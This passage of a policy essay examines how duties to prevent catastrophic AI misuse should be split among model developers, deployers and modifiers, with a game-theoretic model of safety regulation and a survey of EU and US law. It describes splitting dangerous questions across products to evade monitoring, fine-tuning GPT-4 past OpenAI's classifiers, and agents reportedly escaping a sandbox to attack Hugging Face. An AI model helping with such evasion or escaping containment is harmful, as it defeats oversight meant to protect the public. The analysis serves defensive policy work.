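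The developer's tests may not cover the deployer's product. According to the Frontier Model Forum, parts of a system that work correctly alone can create new weaknesses when combined. It also notes that after a developer removes dangerous material from a model's training data, someone can put the same knowledge into the documents the model reads while it answers. A company that connects a model to a private library of pathogen research may therefore restore abilities that the developer tried to leave out. This could happen without the developer knowing about the library or the company knowing that the developer had excluded such material on purpose.

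A deployer also sees only its own customers. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 300 questions and asks 30 of them in each of ten products built on the same model. Each deployer sees one customer asking a few odd questions. The developer receives all 300, but they are mixed in with other requests from ten business clients, perhaps with no sign that one person sent them.

Deployers could attach a code to each request that identifies the user without revealing their name. The developer could then follow one person's requests within a product. The companies would have to share identity information to recognise the same person across all ten products, and this would somewhat reduce every customer's privacy. If the products relied on several developers' models, no company would receive all the questions.

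### A hospital, a laboratory, a reseller and a download

How much a deployer can prevent varies greatly, as four invented cases show.

A hospital that offers patients a chatbot for questions about appointments and medicines can require them to log in, limit the subjects it covers and give it no access to medical equipment. These precautions are inexpensive and worth taking, because a careless hospital could end up providing a powerful general-purpose model to anyone who finds its website. But the hospital cannot do much to reduce the overall danger, since an attacker has little reason to choose its chatbot if other products offer the same model with fewer restrictions. It would also be unreasonable to expect a hospital to test whether the model can help someone design a virus.

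Customers of a laboratory-automation company describe the experiments they want to an AI assistant, and robots carry them out. The company supplies the practical skill that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the hard part of making a weapon. It knows who ordered the experiment, which organisms and materials it involves and where the results will go. It can refuse to run the experiment, and a jailbreak that works on the assistant may not get past a biologist who reviews the order. It makes sense to give the company a heavy duty to prevent misuse, even if the developer's safeguards are excellent. A customer could still divide a project among several laboratories so that each receives a harmless-looking part, and the company would need help from governments or other laboratories to notice.

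A reseller offers many businesses access to models through a single account or platform. It can verify those businesses, investigate unusual volumes of requests and cut off a client. It may also notice a pattern across several clients that none of them could see alone. But it may not know its clients' users, and having many clients makes close supervision difficult. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

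A reseller also earns more when clients use more, so it has a financial reason not to question them closely. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could vet companies that want to modify their models and turn away those with a record of breaking the rules. That would require a central register, and a similar one could stop clients banned by one reseller from moving to another. These measures would not affect illicit resellers, which sell access to people who want to avoid the checks.

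In the remaining case, an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a private computer. The attacker is then also the deployer, so a law requiring deployers to verify users, monitor accounts and report misuse would achieve nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposed rule for anyone who hosts a model would help if the attacker used a hosting company's copy, but not in this case.

A deployer's duty can prevent misuse only if the attacker has to go through an honest and reasonably competent deployer. For example, a robotic laboratory can still stop a customer who planned an experiment with a downloaded model, because the customer needs its robots to run the experiment. If an attacker needs only a private computer, no deployer is in a position to stop the misuse.

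### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of its own AI tools during the theft. The theft was far from a mass-casualty attack, but it shows how much can depend on a deployer's precautions.

Constantin (2026) reports the exchange's account of the attack in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its currency, downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, with an offer from an invented company. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief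 executive, the attackers had the engineer download a coding test that contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious program against the service that authorises transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denies it.

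Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's use of AI was the new element. The attackers otherwise relied on familiar methods and ordinary failures, such as reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," he said. If he is right, the theft is stronger evidence of the danger of connecting AI to valuable systems than of the power of AI. The attackers might have reached the wallets without the tool.

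A frontier developer could probably have done little to stop this. The attackers worked from an employee's computer, inside a company that had approved the tool, so their requests may have looked like an engineer's normal work. Binance was in a much better position to limit what the tool could access and to require separate approval for large transfers.

Binance's response suggests that it agrees at least in part. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. In late November its co-chief executive, Yi He, said that Binance would limit employees to the information their jobs require, after it had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) adds that three outside security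 companies will audit the exchange. Yi He's remarks show how a company can weaken its own defences when it rushes to adopt AI, though they do not prove that the looser permissions let the thieves in.

Segal also noticed that employees who suspect a job interview was a trap may hesitate to report it, because they would have to admit to having looked for another job, perhaps on a company laptop. He had no evidence that this delayed anyone at Binance. He advises companies to promise in advance that they won't punish people who come forward, which takes almost no effort. He also advises engineers to run unfamiliar code on a virtual machine (a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards). This would have kept the fake coding test away from Binance's systems.

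### Companies that modify a model

A deployer may fail to stop an attacker from misusing a model. A downstream developer can also make the model more dangerous by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards.

Techniques applied after a model's main training can improve it greatly. Williams and colleagues cite a study of such techniques, which include teaching the model to use a search engine, having it produce several answers and choose the best, and writing software that lets it work as an agent. For most of the techniques, achieving the same gain through the original training would have taken more than five times as much computing power, and for many it would have taken more than twenty times as much. A developer might therefore correctly find that its model falls below a dangerous threshold, and another company could then improve the model enough to cross it.

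A downstream developer can also remove safeguards without the original developer noticing. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own interface to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. The researchers got past checks on the training data and the classifiers that scan requests and answers, even though the fine-tuning ran on machines that OpenAI controlled.

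Developers have looked for protections beyond refusals, such as unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore that knowledge. The experiments that Williams and colleagues review show that a developer shouldn't assume its safeguards will last once other people can change the model. Those experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't establish how much of a 2026 model's protection would survive such changes.

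Williams and colleagues nevertheless found surprisingly few verified cases where a modified model had caused harm. They suggest this is because the link is hard to prove and because journalists focus on the misuse without asking whether anyone had modified the model. They compare three ways governments could respond.

| Policy | What it could involve | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
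| **Regulate downstream developers** | Registration, tests of the modified model, replacement of lost safeguards and reports of incidents | A regulator can act directly against the company that made a dangerous change | There are thousands of them, and many cannot identify or repair the risks they create |
| **Regulate the original developers** | Tests of likely modifications, checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning and a margin of safety | The rules apply to a few companies with money and expertise | Developers cannot foresee every change, and many of the measures are impractical for open-weight models |
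| **Add no new regulation** | Voluntary guidance and clearer rules on who pays for harm | It costs little and leaves small companies free to experiment | Companies may ignore the guidance, and courts act only after the harm |

Regulating only the original developers would also leave a loophole. A company could obey a ban on training with certain dangerous data, then have a subsidiary fine-tune the model on the same data. But a strict rule could lead developers to forbid all modifications, including those that make a model safer or more useful to doctors.

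Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue voluntary guidance for both frontier and downstream developers. They also recommend that any regulation of frontier developers require those companies to consider how others might modify their models and to guard against the most dangerous changes where they can. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and be ready to impose duties on some downstream developers.

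Their sketch of those duties would cover only modifications of models that the law already regulates. The rules would apply to a company that had knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe that its changes might create an unacceptable risk, such as a large improvement on tasks relevant to dangerous work. The company would have to register and describe its changes, and show that the risk remained acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk, perhaps by adding safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment.

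This approach would spare most small companies, which makes sense because thousands of them make harmless changes. But it handles accidental damage poorly, because neither condition applies to a company that doesn't know it has weakened a model's refusals. A short test of refusals before and after fine-tuning would catch many of these cases. The original developer could supply the test, since Williams and colleagues suggest that developers provide ways to evaluate modified models.

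A terrorist would not register a modified model either. The rule could still be useful if it let the authorities act, before any attack, against someone who had deliberately removed the safeguards. But it would be hard to enforce against a person working in private.

### How each side answers the other

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either. Narayanan and Kapoor don't completely rule out measures in the model, since they accept that training models to refuse has some use. They also make an exception for material that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children.

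A correction to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay helps show where the line should fall. The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person pictured agreed, so it would have to refuse all intimate images. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this but added that many developers consider such a refusal worthwhile. Society loses much less when a model won't produce nude pictures than when it won't write emails.

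The same comparison supports refusing requests about the most dangerous parts of virology. These refusals harm vaccine research, but a developer can justify many more unnecessary refusals when a mistake could contribute to a pandemic than when it could lead to a fraudulent email. The argument from context is therefore weakest for the worst kinds of misuse, as long as the developer keeps its restrictions narrow.

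A developer may have to refuse a vaccine researcher's request only because it doesn't know who is asking. A university or laboratory company does know, which is a good argument for downstream responsibility. If such an organisation verified its scientists and supervised their work, and the developer had some way to confirm this, the developer could safely allow them more. Its restrictions would then block less legitimate research.

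A law teacher who commented on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published it, noted that societies regulate the safety of aircraft and medicines even though people can misuse those too. The comparison has limits, because much of that regulation concerns ordinary or careless use. Developers could also object that they shouldn't have to answer for every crime committed with a general-purpose tool, but the comparison does show that the possibility of misuse doesn't excuse the maker from building a reasonably safe product.

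Developers and deployers also have reasons not to look for dangerous uses. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that finds one it can't prevent must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it anyway, so it may prefer not to find out. They want independent experts to test for such uses. A deployer that examines its customers closely may also find that it has to turn some of them away.

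Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed outside the developer, but they think that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, should morally bear some of the cost of the harmful ones. People who had no part in building the model pay for much of the defence. A hospital that pays staff to watch its chatbot for attackers, for example, is already bearing part of the cost of misuse.

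## How a duty on one firm changes what the other does

Suppose a law required the hospital to monitor its chatbot for misuse. The developer of the underlying AI model, knowing the hospital had to comply, might spend less on its own safeguards. The public would be safer only if the hospital added more protection than the developer took away.

Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, compares AI safety with food safety in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and suppliers have no duties, suppliers can relax their own checks because they expect restaurants to do a final inspection. This is a form of free-riding, or benefiting from other people's effort instead of contributing.

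*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) shows mathematically that a weak safety rule for companies that adapt AI models can make their products less safe than no rule at all. It also shows that suitable rules for both the developer and the company adapting its model can make the product safer and both companies more profitable.

### How the game works

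The setting is a game in the economist's sense, in which each player does what is most profitable while anticipating what the other will do. A developer makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular market, such as summarising doctors' notes. The specialist may fine-tune the model or only build software around it, so "specialist" covers both downstream developers and deployers.

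The regulator moves first and announces any safety floors, the minimum safety levels a company must reach. The developer then invests in performance (how well the product does its job) and safety (anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, including filters against misuse). The specialist can add to both but cannot reduce either. Finally, the companies sell the product and divide the revenue. If either company declines to take part, both earn nothing.

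| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α₀, β₀ | Performance and safety when the developer hands over the model |
| α₁, β₁ | Performance and safety of the finished product |
| rₐ, rᵦ | Revenue from each unit of performance and each unit of safety in the finished product |
| δ | The developer's share of the revenue; the specialist receives 1 − δ |
| C₀, C₁ | The developer's and the specialist's costs |
| θ₀, θ₁ | The safety floors: β₀ must be at least θ₀, and β₁ at least θ₁ |

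The two profits are:

Developer: δ(rₐα₁ + rᵦβ₁) − C₀(α₀, β₀)

Specialist: (1 − δ)(rₐα₁ + rᵦβ₁) − C₁(α₁ − α₀, β₁ − β₀)

Both companies earn money from the finished product, but each pays only for what it adds. Adding *x* units of performance and *y* units of safety costs cₐₐ*x*² + 2cₐᵦ*xy* + cᵦᵦ*y*², and each company has its own values of *c*. Because of the squared terms, each further improvement costs more than the last. The middle term is positive if safety work makes performance more expensive and negative if it makes performance cheaper.

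### The basic case without rules

In the paper's basic case, each unit of performance or safety brings in 1 unit of revenue, which the companies split evenly. Adding *x* units of either costs *x*², and no cost term combines the two, so decisions about safety don't affect decisions about performance.

The specialist moves last. Adding *x* units of safety earns it 0.5*x* and costs it *x*², so it does best by adding 0.25 units, whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this, so it knows that each unit of safety it provides will raise the total by one unit and earn it 0.5. It therefore also stops at 0.25, and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

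Each company earns 0.25 from safety and spends 0.0625 on it, for a profit of 0.1875. Each makes the same profit from performance, so its total profit is 0.375.

### A weak rule for the specialist

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the specialist alone, below the product's current safety of 0.5. If the developer then invests nothing in safety, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.4 itself. The developer's revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it no longer spends 0.0625, so its profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

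Without the rule, this would not have been worthwhile, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer would have earned only 0.125 from safety.

By the same reasoning, the developer switches to investing nothing when the floor θ₁ rises above 0.375. For a floor between 0.25 and 0.5, investing nothing earns the developer 0.5θ₁, which exceeds 0.1875 once θ₁ is above 0.375. Below that point, both companies behave as before. Just above it, safety drops by a quarter, from 0.5 to about 0.375. The loss shrinks as the floor rises and disappears at 0.5.

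Regulators often start with a legal requirement slightly weaker than current practice, because companies can hardly object to it. In this game, such a requirement may fall in the harmful range.

A stricter rule for the specialist alone raises safety. With a floor of 0.6, the finished product reaches 0.6, although the developer still contributes nothing. With a floor above 0.75, the specialist would lose money on the product overall, so the developer has to help in some way to keep the specialist in business.

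### Rules for both companies

Suppose instead that the regulator sets a floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1.0 for the finished product. Each company now provides 0.5 units of safety at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue. Each company's profit from safety rises from 0.1875 to 0.25, and safety doubles. These profits match the worked example in an earlier version of the paper, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), which considers safety alone.

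| Rule | Developer's safety | Specialist's addition | Total safety | Developer's total profit | Specialist's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.3750 | 0.3750 |
| Specialist alone, 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| Specialist alone, 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.4875 | 0.1275 |
| Developer alone, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.3525 | 0.4500 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

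The companies don't choose this outcome by themselves because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue. Promising each other to do more wouldn't help. Once the developer had provided 0.5, the specialist's profit from safety would be 0.3125 if it added only 0.25, but 0.25 if it kept its word. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't provide the 0.5.

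A rule that binds both companies solves the problem because it lets each rely on the other to do its part. Economists call such a rule a commitment device. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The same table shows a less flattering reason a developer may support regulation. The developer also gains from a rule that applies only to the specialist, and in the 0.6 case it earns more than it does when both have duties. A developer's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the regulation is good, and it matters whether the developer is asking for duties on itself or on its customers.

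### How general the results are

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor for the specialist alone will backfire in a wide class of games with quadratic costs. Their condition is that, for each company,

cₐᵦ < min(√(cₐₐcᵦᵦ), cₐₐrᵦ/rₐ, cᵦᵦrₐ/rᵦ)

Without regulation, both companies would invest in both safety and performance if the two kinds of work are independent or make each other cheaper. If safety work makes performance much more expensive, a company may give up one of them altogether.

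The published theorem appears to misplace the harmful floor, setting it just below β₀, the developer's own unregulated level. In the basic case that floor is just under 0.25, and investing nothing would cut the developer's profit from safety to about 0.125. The first version of the paper sets the floor just below β₁, the unregulated total, which fits the worked figures. With the floor just below β₁, the theorem's condition is enough to make cutting safety profitable for the developer, so the main result still holds.

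A floor can backfire only if it is below the unregulated total, because a specialist that complies with a floor at or above that total must at least match it.

A rule for the developer alone doesn't backfire in this game either. The developer cannot leave the work to someone else, and the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. If extra safety became less valuable as the product became safer, the specialist would reduce its contribution, but by less than the developer increased its own.

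Giving both companies duties is not enough if the duties are weak. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the specialist, the developer provides only 0.1 and the total falls to 0.45. To remove the danger completely in the basic case, the developer's floor must be at least 0.25, the amount it would have provided anyway.

In the basic case without rules, the companies can't increase total safety by changing how they share the revenue. A larger share for one means a smaller share for the other, and one company's extra investment exactly offsets the other's cut, leaving total safety at 0.5.

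The first version of the paper works through an example with a floor of 0.49, in which the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit from safety. The developer takes almost 88% of the revenue, each company provides 0.245, and the specialist makes no profit. Safety still falls slightly, to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues then solved 49,686 versions of the game with different floors and splits, tested three ways of bargaining, and found harmful rules under all three. But the harmful range was narrow and the loss of safety was modest. A wider range of rules benefited both companies.

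More detailed contracts might do better than a simple split. For example, a developer could promise a particular level of safeguards and pay a penalty if it fell short. This would work only if the deployer could check the safeguards, and few deployers can.

### Evidence from other industries

All of this is theoretical. Laufer and colleagues had few AI safety laws whose effects they could study, and they warn against reading their numbers as measurements of any real policy. They offer comparisons instead.

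The closest parallel is with Amazon's delivery contractors. Journalists documented fatal crashes involving these firms and the strict financial and management policies Amazon used to pressure them. Amazon denies liability, saying the contractors are responsible. Some labour regulators favour "joint employment", under which the companies that shape a worker's conditions share the duty to protect that worker. The case shows how a powerful company can leave safety to a weaker one, but it doesn't show that a weak rule for contractors made the roads more dangerous than no rule would have.

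Early internet law created a different problem from free-riding, because it punished the company that made an effort. In two American cases in the 1990s, courts held the online service Prodigy liable for its users' posts because it moderated them, while CompuServe escaped liability because it didn't. The rulings gave online services a reason to stop moderating, which is partly why Congress changed the law. Similarly, a deployer that becomes liable only once it starts looking for dangerous customers may prefer not to look.

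### Who pays to prevent a catastrophe?

In the game, companies invest in safety because customers pay for it. A bank will pay for a chatbot that doesn't reveal account details. It has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of the harm would fall on people other than the bank and its customers.

This leaves much less room for a rule to backfire. Suppose the basic case changes only in that customers pay 0.1 for each unit of safety instead of 1. Without rules, the finished product has a safety level of 0.05. Only floors between 0.0375 and 0.05 reduce safety, by at most 0.0125. If customers pay nothing for safety, neither company invests in it, so there is none for a rule to reduce. Any misuse rule worth passing would probably require more safety than customers already pay for, so it would raise safety in this game even if it applied only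 to deployers.

Making the specialist do all the work would still be a wasteful way to raise safety. If customers pay nothing and the specialist alone has to reach 0.4, it spends 0.16. Two companies that provide 0.2 each spend only 0.08 in total. So there is still a case for dividing the work, at least while both companies can do it.

However, the prospect that both companies will profit from regulation mostly disappears. When customers pay 0.1 per unit and the companies contribute equally, both gain only from rules that require a total of less than 0.15, and stricter rules cost them money. Governments therefore shouldn't expect companies to welcome a rule strict enough to protect outsiders, or treat their opposition as a sign that the rule is badly designed.

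Developers spend money on preventing catastrophic misuse, though customers give them little reason to. Anthropic's weapons classifiers even annoyed some customers by blocking harmless requests. How a duty on deployers affects this kind of effort depends on the developer's motive.

Suppose customers pay nothing for safety, but the developer fears the blame for a disaster and values each unit of safety in the finished product at 0.5. Without rules, the developer provides 0.25 and the specialist provides nothing, which gives the developer a benefit of 0.0625 after costs. With a floor of θ₁ for the specialist, the developer can invest nothing and gain 0.5θ₁, which is more than 0.0625 whenever θ₁ is above 0.125. A floor of 0.15 would therefore reduce safety from 0.25 to 0.15, a loss of 40%, compared with at most 25% in the basic case. Even a conscientious developer can free-ride if it cares only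 about the final result and believes that someone else will make the product safe.

If a developer works to prevent misuse because of its own public promise, its staff's expectations or a law that applies to it directly, it has less reason to cut back when deployers acquire duties. This is an argument for giving developers duties that don't depend on what deployers do.

### What the game leaves out

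The game measures safety as a single quantity, so the specialist can always make up for what the developer leaves undone. In practice, a deployer can check its customers' identities but cannot retrain the model. The effect of a downstream rule therefore depends on what it requires. If it requires only a particular effort, such as monitoring accounts, the deployer can comply while a serious weakness in the model remains. If it requires a result that the deployer cannot achieve alone, the deployer must find a safer model or leave the market, and the developer loses revenue unless it improves its safeguards. But a regulator would then need a reliable way to test for that result, and even developers' own tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons are often inconclusive.

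There is also no attacker in the game. An attacker looks for the weakest product, so raising average safety may achieve little. Laufer and colleagues give an example with one developer and three specialists, in healthcare, law and finance. Setting the same safety floor for all three specialists makes all three products less safe, while setting floors for the developer as well makes the least safe product safer.

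Rules for only one industry could be worse. Suppose a developer supplies the same model to two specialists, each on the terms of the basic case. Without rules, the developer provides 0.5 units of safety because it earns revenue from both products. Each specialist adds 0.25, so both products reach 0.75. Now a regulator sets a floor of 0.8 for one specialist, perhaps because it works in healthcare. The developer no longer earns anything extra from that product by making the model safer, so it cuts its contribution to 0.25. The healthcare product rises to 0.8, but the other falls to 0.5. An attacker who can choose between them is now better off, even though the rule was strict and the regulated company obeyed it.

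This makes industry-specific rules a poor substitute for duties on the developer, though such rules can be a useful addition. The developer's safeguards protect every product built on its model, including those in industries no regulator has thought about.

Laufer and colleagues consider only one developer, and they suggest that competition between several could make backfiring less likely. Specialists with a legal duty would prefer a model with good safeguards because they would have less to add. This seems right for deployers that can judge a model's safeguards, and published test results would help those that can't. But such competition would not stop attackers from moving to a rival's model.

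Open-weight models fit the game badly. When an attacker runs such a model privately, there is no separate deployer on whom the developer could free-ride. The assumption that the specialist can never reduce safety also fails, and the finding that rules for the developer alone don't backfire depends on it. In a second version of the paper, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) acknowledge that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, especially when its weights are open, and leave the problem for later work. If an attacker can remove every safeguard the developer added, a minimum safety standard for the developer offers no protection unless it requires safeguards that survive fine-tuning or keeps the most dangerous models closed.

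For models whose weights stay closed, the most useful practical lesson is that the developer's duty should come first. In the basic case and in each of the variations above, a rule for the specialist cannot reduce safety if the developer is already required to provide at least as much safety as it would have provided voluntarily. A duty set at that voluntary level adds nothing to the developer's costs. A voluntary safety framework is a weaker guarantee because the company can revise it, perhaps after a new rule for deployers gives it a reason to.

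In the game, the regulator announces the floors once and never changes them. Real rules can be strengthened later, so even a weak one may be worth having. Michael Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, wants a strong international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but thinks light rules may be easier to pass in the meantime. A modest duty on deployers could give a regulator the staff and incident reports it needs to justify duties on developers later. It could also let legislators believe they had dealt with the problem, and the developer would have reason to encourage that belief because it profits from the weak rule.

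## What the law asks of each party

Legislators have put most duties to prevent catastrophic misuse on frontier developers and very few on deployers. Some of these duties, such as testing a model, apply before any harm occurs. The law can also make a company pay after a disaster, in which case a court must decide whether a developer or deployer is liable for what a criminal did.

### The European Union's AI Act

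The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that this category depends on a model's capabilities, while the Act's "high-risk" category depends on uses such as hiring or policing. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate other models.

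The provider of such a model, usually a frontier developer, must test it, including with simulated attacks. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. These duties began in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

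A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties by other means. Signatories have to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and they report to the Commission's AI Office on each model before releasing it.

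Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must act to reduce the risk, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model. Anthropic no longer promises in its own policy to stop, but it has signed the Code, so it remains subject to a similar requirement. The company still chooses the criteria for acceptable risk, though a regulator can now question them. OpenAI and Google also signed, while Meta refused.

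Deployers have much lighter duties. An organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. They would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, because they mainly protect the people a system makes decisions about.

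Under the AI Act, a hospital that builds a chatbot must make sure patients know they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't have to look for attackers among them. The Act also doesn't require a company with a robotic laboratory to find out whether a customer is planning a biological weapon. Other laws control dangerous pathogens, but the AI Act imposes no special duty on the deployer that may be best able to stop such an attack.

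### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third as much computing power as the original training. If the model has systemic risk and the company can't find out how much computing power its original training used, the cutoff is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold.

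Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations to do so. Typical fine-tuning would use under 1% of the original training compute, or less than 6 × 10²³ operations, so a company could remove the model's refusals with about a thirtieth of the computing power that would bring it under the rule.

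The guidelines spare small companies, but computing power is a poor measure of how much danger a modification adds. The trigger Williams and colleagues suggested, knowingly weakening a model's safeguards, would cover this case.

### California and New York

California's current law followed a dispute over whether developers should be held responsible when other people misuse their models. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill covered harm that a model "materially enabled" as well as harm it caused, so a developer could have been liable for its part in someone else's attack.

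Critics argued that no developer could foresee or control everything people did with its model, especially if its weights were public. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, which was arguably already a duty under negligence law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that safety depends on context.

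The state's next attempt, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and contains no general duty of reasonable care. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

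Deployers have no duties under SB 53. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model counts as a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer whose dangerous model was stolen would not have to report the theft under this provision until someone was hurt, so the duty does little to prevent the first catastrophe. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

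New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Developers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the state will set up an office to oversee them.

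| Law | Status in December 2026 | Frontier developer | Deployer | Company that modifies a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Duties on model providers in force | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the weights, report incidents | Duties for high-risk uses, mostly unrelated to catastrophic misuse | Becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original computing power |
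| **California's SB 53** | In force | Publish and follow a framework, report critical incidents | None | Covered only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Signed; starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | None | Largely as in California |

### Proposals in Congress and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress have proposed three serious bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

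The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least demanding. It would have independent organisations check models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an earlier version that scaled developers' duties to their size. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also have independent organisations check models, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

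The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. This would also help guard against insiders and thieves. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the government could limit how fast their capabilities grew. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines the draft, which two Democrats and one Republican support. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

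The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That describes the attack on Hugging Face better than it describes misuse. If a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen and gets it, the model has done what its user intended but not what its developer intended. The bill's final wording would have to make clear whether developers are liable in such a case.

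None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a marked change from earlier in the year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June draft that would have displaced state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September Senate draft that would also have displaced them, in exchange for a duty of care on AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports a separate House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

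The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know which standards the auditors should apply. An auditor could still provide some of the independent checking that the companies' own safety frameworks lack. The six have made no equivalent promise on behalf of the many companies that deploy their models.

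### Negligence

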